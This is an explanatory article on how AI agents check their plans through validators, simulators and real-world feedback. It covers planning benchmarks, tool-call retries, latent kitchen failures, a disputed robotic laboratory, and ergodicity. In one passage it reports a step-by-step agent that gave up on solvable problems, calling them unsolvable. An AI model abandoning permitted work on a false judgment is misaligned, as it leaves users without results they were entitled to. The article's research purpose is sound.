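# Real-world feedback as a verifier for AI agents when failure cannot be undone

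## What is a verifier, and what kinds of feedback can an agent get?

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and sees what follows. Some agents are robots, and many of the newer ones are programs that let a large language model (LLM) issue commands to other software. Any agent needs a way to find out whether its plans work, and anything that judges a plan or an action is a verifier. A verifier can be a program that compares the plan with written rules, a simulation, a human reviewer or a second language model. The real world is also a verifier, since the agent can carry out the plan and see whether it succeeds. Verifiers differ in how reliable they are, how much they reveal about a mistake and how much harm a mistake can do. A failed run in a simulation wastes some computing time, while a failed run in the real world can destroy something that nobody can restore.

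### Agents, environments and attempts

An agent migrating a company's customer database from an old server to a new one can count the records in a table, copy a table, switch the company's application to the new server, and delete the old database. The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and rewards R(s, a). Here, a state records which tables are on each server and which server the application uses. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For example, copying a table might succeed 98% of the time and leave a truncated copy 2% of the time. The reward is a number that scores each step, such as 1 for the step that completes a working migration and 0 for every other step.

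An agent seldom sees the whole state of its environment. For example, a record count may match even though one column holds garbage. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) follows the textbook convention and describes an agent by its policy, the rule that determines its next call from its history of calls and observations. The paper also separates actions that inspect the environment, such as counting records, from actions that change it, such as deleting a table.

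An episode is one attempt from start to finish. A reset returns the environment to an earlier state so that another attempt can begin. In the migration, an engineer might do this by restoring a snapshot of both servers. An action is irreversible if the agent cannot restore what was there before with the means it has. Deleting the old database is irreversible when no backup exists. It is also irreversible for the agent when the only backup is a tape in a vault that only the administrator can open, even though the company could still restore the data.

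### Validators, simulators and critiques

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, usually assumes that every action has one certain effect, which makes its model simpler than an MDP. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write a planning task as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where s₀ is the starting state, G is the set of goal states and γ is a transition function. An action is inapplicable in a state if γ gives no result for that pair. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes, with s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t), and the final state s_T is in G.

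A validator is a verifier that checks a plan against a formal model of this kind without carrying it out. Most planning researchers use VAL, which reads models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for stating what each action requires and what it changes. Suppose the model of the migration allows the old database to be deleted only once the application runs on the new server. The validator steps through the plan "copy, delete, switch over", finds that the deletion comes too early, and rejects the plan without moving any customer records. But its verdict is reliable only if the model is accurate and complete. If a payroll program also reads the old database and the model omits this, the validator will accept a plan that stops the payroll.

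A simulator is a program that imitates the environment and that users can restart at will. For the migration, it could be a pair of test servers with a copy of the data, where the agent runs the whole plan and checks the result. Engineers write some simulators by hand. Others, known as world models, learn from data to predict the result of an action.

A verifier's verdict can be more or less detailed. Outcome feedback reports only how things ended, as a success, a failure or a score. A critique identifies what is wrong and where. Language models can produce both kinds of feedback fluently, but their judgments are inconsistent. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini grade the same set of plans three times. On a task about arranging meetings, the success rate varied by 12 percentage points between gradings.

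### The generate, test and critique loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed LLM-Modulo, a design in which a language model only guesses at plans and verifiers check them. They argued that LLMs cannot plan or check plans by themselves but are very good at guessing what a plan might look like.

The model receives the problem and proposes a complete plan, which a bank of critics then examines. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is applicable or whether the plan stays within its resources. VAL can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and the framework allows language models to do this. Critics may need the plan in different notations, so a translation module, often the same language model, rewrites it for each. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the user or to the program that executes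 it. Otherwise, a controller turns the critics' findings into the next prompt. The simplest controller passes on the findings in rotation. A more elaborate one summarises them, or steers the model towards a different kind of plan when it keeps proposing variations on one bad idea. The model then proposes another plan, and the loop repeats until a plan passes or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

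People help write the domain model once per domain and clarify the specification once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the inner loop, partly to save labour and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. In the same way, a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer.

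A critic can give more or less away when it rejects a plan. In the migration, the levels that Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish would look roughly like this:

| Feedback | What the agent would receive |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | No, try again. |
| One fault | Step 2 deletes the old database while the application still uses it. |
| All faults | Step 2 deletes the old database while the application still uses it, and no step copies the orders table. |
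| Suggested repair | Copy both tables, switch the application over, and only then delete the old database. |

Suppose a ten-step plan has one wrong step, and the agent can think of one alternative for each step. The alternative to the wrong step would fix the plan, while each of the other nine would replace a correct step with a wrong one. A critique that identifies the wrong step lets the agent correct the plan on its next attempt. If the agent learns only that the plan was rejected, it has to try the alternatives one at a time, and in the worst case it fails nine more times before it succeeds.

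The loop guarantees soundness, meaning that any plan it outputs is correct according to the models behind the hard critics. It does not guarantee completeness, meaning that it may fail to find a plan even when one exists, because the critics can only filter what the language model proposes.

### What the loop achieved

The early tests used problems mostly from PlanBench, a benchmark suite for language models. In its best-known domain, Blocks World, a robot hand restacks a few blocks into a required arrangement. Without help, GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 such problems, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model that Kambhampati and colleagues listed, solved 59%. When VAL, a program that validates plans, gave feedback on each attempt, performance on Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities, it reached 70%.

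The loop with VAL helped less on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as Blocks World but disguises the names of actions and objects. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but unaided models scored below 5%, and the loop raised the score only to about 10%. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble producing plausible candidates, which left little for VAL to accept.

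They also cite experiments in which the model criticised and revised its own answers. In graph colouring, where no two linked points may share a colour, GPT-4 did worse this way than when it gave a single answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

### Can models plan without a checker?

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) was an early challenge to the claim that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. Its prompting method, AoT+, gives the model worked examples of a search, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and has it periodically restate the current position of the blocks or packages so that it does not lose track. The model does all of this in one long answer, with no outside checker. With AoT+, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 80% of the Logistics problems, against 82% and 70% for LLM-Modulo,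 and it used about a third as much text on Blocksworld. With a Claude model, however, LLM-Modulo solved only 19% of the Blocksworld problems, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved 43%. A loop that returns the first plan to pass a sound check should not do worse than a single attempt with the same prompt, so differences in prompts or settings probably account for some of the gap. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also disputes the older finding on self-criticism, with tests on Blocksworld and a disguised version of it.

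Newer reasoning models have changed the picture more than any prompt did. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 fresh tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and later extended their tests to models of 2026. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks; theirs have up to 477, and some plans run past 1,000 steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts results from this much harder test under the name PlanBench, which invites confusion between the two. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, as a stricter form of the Mystery test. The numbers of tasks solved were:

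| System | Original names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even under random names, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks when the names were random.

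On PlanBench itself, scores depend heavily on the model. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. When the models instead translated the problems into PDDL and left the search to a planning program, the scores were 97% and 100%. GPT-5-mini graded these answers, and its grading is unsteady, as described above, but that can't explain a gap of more than 60 points. Disguising the problems still hurts some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the relations in Blocksworld problems step by step, and valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model they tested never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or inapplicable actions.

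The strong form of the 2024 claim therefore no longer holds for the best models on these tests, but there is still a narrower case for a checker. The models planned without feedback from a checker, but both studies still used formal tools to evaluate the results. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and threw out the ones that failed, and Sel and colleagues also used PDDL to score answers. Stanford HAI notes that a conventional planner produces correct plans when it finds a solution, whereas a language model can produce a plausible sequence with an invalid step. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a validator would have needed another way to tell which.

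### Forgiving environments and hidden verifiers

Kambhampati and colleagues had another reason for doubt, which the newer scores don't resolve. They reviewed papers that credited LLM agents with planning and found that several of the tasks let an agent ignore how one part of its plan might interfere with another. Some tasks had only a single subgoal. Others took place in a world that was "forgiving and ergodic", which means, roughly, that an agent can recover from any mistake. One of their examples is AlfWorld, a text-based household environment in which papers on two well-known prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, had reported successes. An agent that puts a mug on the wrong shelf there can pick it up and try again, so with enough attempts it may reach the goal without ever having had a correct plan.

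They also pointed out that the simulator in the AlfWorld experiments, and in similar ones in the video game Minecraft, already served as a verifier, though researchers often failed to acknowledge it as one. The simulator blocks impossible actions and shows the results of possible ones, so the success is due to both the model and the simulator. Somebody also has to write the simulator, and writing one for a company's servers and everything that depends on them may be harder than writing the plan.

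Sel and colleagues take the other side of the dispute but recognise the same difficulty. They argue that ordinary step-by-step prompting falls short in non-ergodic problems, where one misstep can leave the agent in a state it cannot recover from, so they teach the model to backtrack. But the model backtracks within its written answer, before anyone executes anything, so this protects the agent only as far as the model correctly predicts the effect of each step.

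Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 tasks, each described in ordinary language and backed by a hidden PDDL model. In the offline version, the agent submits a complete plan. In the online version, it acts through tools, and a single inapplicable action ends the episode. Their reasoning is that such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system. The online version should be no harder, because an agent can work out the whole plan first, as it would offline, and then execute it within the allowed number of calls. Yet the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline and only 40% online. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and inapplicable actions ended most of the failed episodes. Adding a critic or a memory of past failures did not improve results. One of the four models tested was Gemini 2.0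 Flash-Lite, a small model of an older generation, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

Even in that benchmark, a fatal error ends only one episode, and the next task starts from an intact state, but the company in the migration example has only one customer database. If neither the formal model nor the test servers include the payroll program, the agent's plan will pass both, and the live system will be the first verifier able to detect the fault, after the deletion. What can an agent learn, and how safely, when the real world is its only verifier?

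## How does the real world's feedback differ from that of a simulator or a validator?

An agent can check a plan with a validator, run it in a simulator, or carry it out in the real world. Only the real run can establish whether the plan works where the user needs it to. But a real run also changes the environment, and it often gives less information about a mistake than a validator or simulator would.

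### Comparing the three sources

| Property | Validator | Simulator | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a query have consequences? | No, because nothing carries out the plan | None outside the simulation | Yes, and some are permanent |
| Can the agent repeat it from the same state? | Always | Yes, after a restart | Only if someone can restore that state |
| Does it show what another action would have done? | Yes, if the agent submits the alternative | Yes, if the agent reruns it from the same point | No, only what followed the action taken |
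| Does it locate the fault? | Often, by naming the first inapplicable step | Sometimes, if the program records the right details | Seldom directly |
| When does feedback arrive? | Before any action | Before any real action | After the action, sometimes by weeks |
| What can it be wrong about? | Anything the model omits or misstates | Anything the program imitates badly | Not the outcome itself, but any report or measurement of it |

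Real-world feedback varies more from task to task than feedback from a simulator or a validator. A chemist who spoils a gram of cheap powder can try again with another gram under nearly the same conditions, but a company that deletes a database with no backup cannot recover it.

Repetition matters because many actions have uncertain results. Suppose copying a table leaves a truncated copy 2% of the time, and the simulator reproduces this rate. In 200 simulated runs, the agent has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one truncated copy (1 − 0.98^200). A single real run has only a 2% chance of revealing the problem, so one success on the live system is weak evidence of how risky the plan was.

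A real run also shows the result of only one course of action. If the migration leaves customers without service for 40 minutes, the agent cannot find out whether copying the tables in another order would have cut the outage to 10, because the old arrangement no longer exists. On test servers, it could try both orders from the same snapshot.

Delayed feedback makes the cause of a failure harder to find. If the payroll program runs at the end of the month, it may fail three weeks after the agent deleted the old database. By then the agent may have taken hundreds of other actions, any of which could be the cause.

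A simulator or validator is only as reliable as its model of the world. A real outcome, such as payroll stopping, doesn't depend on a model's accuracy, but the agent learns of it only through error codes, log entries or sensor readings, which can be missing, late or false.

### A 20-step plan with one wrong step

The earlier ten-step example counted failed attempts but ignored the damage each one may do in the real world. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, one of which is wrong, and the agent knows the right repair for each step but not which step needs it. The agent has run the plan once, and it failed without lasting harm.

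Suppose, as before, that a critique that identifies the faulty step leads to success on the next run, while an agent that learns only pass or fail may try 19 wrong repairs first. If each failed run has a 5% chance of doing damage that rules out any further attempt, the probability of still being able to continue after 19 failed runs is 0.95^19, or about 38%.

The agent will usually find the fault sooner than that. If the wrong step is equally likely to be any of the 20, its average chance of reaching a working plan is

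(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^19) / 20 ≈ 64%.

If two steps are wrong, there are 190 possible pairs, and an agent that gets only a pass or a fail may have to try 189 wrong pairs before the right one. Its chance of surviving all 189 failures is about 0.006%. An agent that gets a critique naming both steps still needs only one more run.

In a simulator, the agent could fail 189 times and lose only computing time. It could also stop a 20-step run after step 10 and inspect the state. If something is already wrong, the fault lies in the first half. By repeatedly halving the range, the agent can find a single faulty step with at most five inspections. This works only if the agent knows what the correct state looks like at each point and the simulator records the actual state. An agent in the real world can sometimes make the same checks as it goes, which is a good reason to inspect the environment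 between actions.

### Does the form of feedback matter in practice?

The calculation assumes an agent that makes perfect use of whatever it receives. Language models don't, and the experiments give a more mixed picture.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 Blocksworld problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the validator rejected the plan, the model started again without being told what had gone wrong. In the other version, the model chose one action at a time in a simulator, which reported whether the action was possible, the new state and whether the blocks had reached their goal. The model could also reset the blocks and start again.

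The extra information helped very little. The model solved 65 problems (63.7%) by writing whole plans and 68 (66.7%) by working step by step, but working step by step used 5.7 times as much text per solved problem. With only one run per problem, a difference of three could easily be chance. The step-by-step agent stopped early on six problems because it judged them unsolvable, although the model had solved four of them by writing a whole plan.

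Göbel and colleagues contrast this with coding agents, which have improved greatly by running their programs and reading error messages and failed tests. Their explanation is that a failed test is objective evidence of a fault, whereas the planning agent had to assess its own progress. They did not test this explanation, and "self-assessed" is not quite the right term for the simulator's feedback, since the simulator computed each new state independently of the model. The agent's real difficulty was that a permitted move can still be a bad one, and putting a block on the wrong stack produces no error. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal after each step, which would directly test their explanation.

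Other researchers have compared scores with written criticism. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, used an online shop, a set of school science experiments and a crafting game. At each step, Llama-3-8B proposed five possible actions. A numerical scorer could then rank them, or a critic could assess in words whether each action was useful, possible and efficient, and suggest a revision. The model then chose its final action. The table gives average scores out of 100, first for the original model and then for a version that the researchers had already trained on expert solutions:

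| Feedback on proposed actions | Original model | Trained on expert solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| Numerical scores | 23.64 | 56.08 |
| Criticism by the model itself | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| Criticism by GPT-4o | 32.28 | 54.04 |
| Criticism by a trained critic | 61.44 | 62.21 |

The trained critic helped the original model far more than the scores did, partly because a critic can suggest an action the model had not proposed, while a score can only select from the five proposals. But the critic was also trained on criticism that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution, so some of the gain came from knowledge of the tasks rather than from the use of words. The numerical scorer was also trained on expert actions, which makes the comparison fairer. The original model was itself a poor critic, and it did worse with its own criticism than with none.

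Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, used criticism during training. In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task once, and a critic that sees the attempt and its score writes eight separate diagnoses. The agent then tries again eight times, once with each diagnosis. The baseline was a standard method that uses only scores. It samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average score over four environments was 70.57 with the baseline and 77.85 with ECHO. On a task that required searching for evidence over many steps, the baseline scored 33.25 and ECHO scored 47.25.

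ECHO rewards a diagnosis according to how much the agent's next attempt improves. If s₀ is the score before the criticism and s₁ the score after it, the critic's reward is

r = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)).

The critic earns about 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and about 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula therefore encourages the critic to find the small faults in attempts that are nearly right.

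The critic has to keep learning because the agent's typical mistakes change as it improves. When Li and colleagues froze the critic, the agent's score on the science tasks fell to 68.58, below the 79.14 it reached with only scores as feedback. They suspect that the outdated critic gave irrelevant diagnoses and the agent followed them.

These results support the view that a good diagnosis is more useful than a score, but ECHO got its diagnoses by repeating tasks. To measure how much a diagnosis helped, it had to return the agent to the start of the same task eight times. This is possible in a simulator but not with a company's only customer database, so an agent that needs a critic for such work would have to use one trained elsewhere.

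### Errors reported after an action succeeded

Suppose the migration agent sends a command to append 10,000 orders to a table on the new server, and the connection times out. The agent sees an error, but the server may have completed the command before the connection failed. If the agent tries again, the table may end up with 20,000 orders.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a command to a software tool by four things: the action a, the response r, the state S before the action and the state S′ after it. Agent designers usually assume that r is an accurate report of the change from S to S′. The paper lists four ways in which this assumption can fail:

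- The response times out after the server has begun or finished the action.
- The action succeeds, but a check straight afterwards still shows the old state.
- Only part of the action takes effect, and the response may still report success.
- Another program has changed the state since the agent last looked, so the action fails.

Their remedy is to check whether an action worked before retrying it. For each action, a programmer writes a condition that should hold if the action worked, such as "the invoice exists and has the right amount". After an unclear response, the software around the agent waits briefly and checks this condition without changing anything. If the condition holds, the software reports success. If it does not, the software repeats the action. If the check is inconclusive, the software waits and checks again. Each action also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that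 lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, each action had a 35% chance of timing out after the agent sent it. The ordinary agent duplicated an action in 72% of runs on the customer task and 76% on the invoice task. With verification before each retry, both rates fell to 20%. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. However, the success condition checks only the customer's status and activation time, so a run could pass even if the customer received two messages.

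The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers instructed the ordinary agent to retry without checking. Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant. The faults were also artificial, and real services may fail in ways that the hand-written checks do not cover. If the server is slow to show a change, a check may lead the agent to conclude that nothing happened and repeat an action that had worked, which may explain some of the remaining duplicates.

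In a separate test on the customer task, the researchers compared blind retrying, verification with a retry, and verification alone, where the agent reported failure if it could not confirm success. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. The corresponding rates were 72% and 28% for verification with a retry, and 80% and 20% for verification alone. The difference between the two forms of verification is too small to rank them with confidence, but the results suggest that when a duplicate would do permanent harm, an agent loses little by checking and then reporting the problem instead of trying again.

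### Mistakes that produce no error

An agent can also make a serious mistake and receive no error message. A latent failure is a mistake whose effect shows only after several steps that seemed to succeed. For example, a kitchen robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and chops salad on the same unwashed board. Each action succeeds, and the first sign of the mistake may be a guest falling ill.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measures such failures in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions, 262 objects and about 46,800 possible interactions. It records two kinds of mistake. An immediate failure is an attempt at an impossible action, such as picking up an egg with a full hand, and the simulator detects it at once. To detect latent failures, the simulator tracks hidden properties such as contamination. A board that touches raw meat becomes contaminated and contaminates the next food. After the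 last step, the simulator checks for remaining problems, such as contaminated food on a plate or a stove that is still on.

Six language models each wrote plans for 100 recipes. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans without any error. Between 29 and 56 of each model's plans contained a latent failure. For five of the models, most of those plans had at least one latent failure that was irreversible, but for GPT-5.4 only 24 of 56 did. The task also demanded a lot of bookkeeping, with about 27 actions per recipe, and a plan with one minor slip counted as a failure.

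"Irreversible" here strictly means that no later action can make the same ingredients safe or otherwise rescue the plan. A cook who noticed the contamination before dinner could throw the salad away and start again with fresh lettuce, but one who didn't notice would serve it.

One might expect feedback after every step to help. Lu and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-5.4 act in the simulated kitchen and see the updated state after each action, using two established methods for combining a model's reasoning with observations, ReAct and Inner Monologue. The averages per plan were:

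| Method | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Irreversible failures | Plans without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |

Feedback nearly eliminated the immediate failures, but latent failures became more common. Lu and colleagues note that the feedback didn't reveal latent failures, and that the extra actions the agent took after each setback created more chances to cause one. Latent failures may also have increased because agents with feedback got further in their plans, for example far enough to handle raw chicken and then contaminate a salad. An agent that treats the absence of errors as proof of success will be wrong most often about the failures that matter most. Asking the model to predict the effects of each action beforehand reduced latent failures.

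Simulators can have the same blind spot. Lu and colleagues note that earlier household environments such as ALFWorld record where objects are and whether they are open or closed, but not whether they are contaminated. A robot could score perfectly in such an environment and still make people ill in a real kitchen. SIMMER detects contamination only because its designers included it. In a real kitchen, bacteria are present whether or not a designer thought of them, but nobody detects them until somebody takes a sample or falls ill.

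### A robot laboratory that misread its results

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a physical experiment even when the experiment produces plenty of data. The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix and heat ingredients, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, in which the powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on its crystal structure. An algorithm acts as the verifier by interpreting this pattern to decide whether the powder contains the intended compound. If it decides the compound is absent, it changes the recipe for the next experiment.

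Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented the system in *Nature*, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The paper's title originally had "novel" in place of "inorganic", and in its abstract they claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemistry World reported that the laboratory performed 21 experiments a day.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded from the A-Lab's results that it had discovered no new materials. In their view, it had misidentified most of its products, and the few it identified correctly were already known.

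Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that the A-Lab had targeted ordered crystals, but two thirds of its claimed successes were probably disordered versions that other chemists had already reported. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions more or less at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chloride salts. X-ray diffraction can often tell the two apart, but it may fail when the elements have very similar numbers of electrons.

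The method of analysis made this worse. The software adjusted a model of the intended compound until its predicted pattern fitted the measured one, but several different structures can produce almost the same pattern. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher has also tried alternatives such as leftover ingredients, mixtures of known compounds and disordered structures. Leeman and colleagues criticised the A-Lab for looking only for confirmation. In his first reply, reported in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the A-Lab's co-leader Gerbrand Ceder conceded that a human could analyse the samples better but maintained that the project had shown what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

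A formal correction followed, which Helix, a Northwestern University publication, dates to January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues state that "new" had meant new to the software that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, with peer review, and found that the system had reached the correct conclusion in 36 cases. The diffraction data were inconclusive for the remaining four. The A-Lab's record is now 36 compounds from 57 targets, as the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes.

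In the correction, the A-Lab team concedes the critics' point about novelty but not their claim that most of the identifications were wrong. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found that chemists had already reported a disordered relative for 22 of the 35 A-Lab compounds it examined. This makes the critics' reading plausible, but it does not show whether the A-Lab made the ordered or the disordered version. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), powder diffraction can answer that question only if researchers fit both an ordered and a disordered model to the data.

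In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, a newer study using the A-Lab, Fei and colleagues (2026) instead began by searching two databases of known crystal structures for a match. This makes it harder to overlook a known compound, although the databases are incomplete. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also recommends a second, independent kind of measurement when the diffraction pattern is ambiguous.

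The chemists could correct the A-Lab's mistakes years later because they still had the diffraction patterns and a misidentified powder does no harm while it is stored. An agent that misread a test of a new medicine, and released the medicine because of that, might not be able to correct its mistake.

### Are logs and error messages a diagnosis?

Live systems produce detailed logs, which give an agent that reads them far more information than a pass or a fail. An error message, for example, may include the exact file and line where a program stopped.

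This is often true, and it probably explains much of the success of coding agents. But somebody had to anticipate the kind of fault and write the check that reports it. A compiler's error message comes from rules about the programming language, and a failed test comes from a programmer's statement of what the program should do. Both resemble a validator that runs inside the environment. Where nobody wrote a check, the log may record a disastrous action as a success. In the migration, the server would confirm that it had deleted the old database. Three weeks later, the payroll program might log that it could not find a table called "employees", and somebody would still have to trace that error to the deletion.

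Language models sometimes fail at this kind of interpretation, and extra information can distract them. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025), two small models steered an agent across a grid to a target. On an empty 16-by-16 grid, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 94% of attempts when the prompt gave only the current state and the model reasoned step by step. When the prompt also described the effects of its earlier moves, success fell to 64%. Adding its rewards and its own summary of its strategy reduced success to zero. The other model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, also did worse with a record of its moves, but recovered almost fully when the prompt included its rewards as well. Both models were already weak when the study appeared, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same record.

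In the 20-step example, a log that helps the agent narrow the fault down to four steps raises its average chance of reaching a working plan from 64% without the log to about 93%. But if the agent misreads the log and starts with four steps that were all correct, it wastes four dangerous runs before it tries any of the other 16, and its chance falls to about 57%.

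## What is a non-ergodic environment, and why does one failure matter so much?

In the 20-step example, each failed run had a 5% chance of preventing any further attempts, which made the environment non-ergodic in the rough sense used so far. But "ergodic" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an environment can be ergodic in one sense but not another. Two concern the states an agent can reach, and a third concerns its average rewards.

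### Three meanings of "ergodic"

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. In symbols:

For all states s and s′, there is a policy π such that P^π(the agent reaches s′ | it starts in s) = 1.

Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Other researchers often call such an environment "communicating". The household with the misplaced mug is ergodic as long as the mug can't break. Moldovan and Abbeel object that papers on exploration present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems lack it. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. They therefore allow only δ-safe policies, which preserve a way back to the starting state with at least a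 chosen probability δ.

A stricter definition uses the idea of a recurrent class, which is a set of states that an agent never leaves once it is inside and keeps revisiting. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, take from a standard textbook the definition that an MDP is ergodic if the states form a single recurrent class under every fixed policy. In symbols:

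For every policy π and all states s and s′, P^π(the agent reaches s′ | it starts in s) = 1.

This condition only changes "there is a policy" to "for every policy", but that makes it much stricter. A robot that can choose to stand still violates it, because a policy of always standing still never takes the robot to another room. Baumann and colleagues call the condition quite restrictive and note that some good results need only a weaker one, in which the agent can get from any state to the states where the best policy operates.

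The weaker condition is also closer to what a user cares about. Taken literally, even the communicating definition fails as soon as an agent sends an email, since nobody can return the world to its earlier state, yet most emails do no lasting harm. In the sense that matters for irreversible mistakes, an environment is non-ergodic if the agent can fall into a trap, which is a state or set of states that no policy can leave and in which the goal is out of reach.

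The third meaning comes from statistics and compares two ways of averaging. Let r_t⁽ⁱ⁾ be the reward at step t of run i. The rewards are ergodic if, for every step t and every run i,

lim_{N→∞} (1/N) Σⱼ r_t⁽ʲ⁾ = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) Σₖ r_k⁽ⁱ⁾

with probability 1, where j counts N separate runs and k counts T steps of one run. The left side is the expected reward at step t, the average over a vast number of agents that all follow the same policy. The right side is what a single agent earns per step over an endless run. Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, in which the two averages only have to agree late in the run.

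Russian roulette is the usual example of how the two can differ. If many people play one round each, about one in six dies, but a single person who keeps playing eventually dies with probability 1.

Whether rewards are ergodic depends on the policy as well as the environment, and rewards can be ergodic even when the agent can't reach every state. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, give the example of an agent that can't leave its initial state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. Its average reward over time and the average across many runs both equal 1.

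### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their paper with the example of a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points if the robot survives, but it passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. If the robot earns nothing when it is destroyed, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points, so it looks better for a single trip.

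To earn anything on trip k, the robot must survive all k trips, which has probability 0.99^k. The expected total over n trips on the direct route is therefore

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

However long the robot works, this total never exceeds 8,910 points, while the safe route earns 80n.

| Trips | Chance of surviving the direct route | Expected total, direct | Total, safe |
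|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 80% | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The safe route overtakes the direct route on trip 23, but each safe trip takes twice as long. If both robots have the same number of time steps, the safe route takes the lead only after about 1,900 steps, when it has earned 7,600 points in 95 trips and the direct route has an expected total of 7,590 points from 190 trips. By then, a robot on the direct route has only a 15% chance of having survived.

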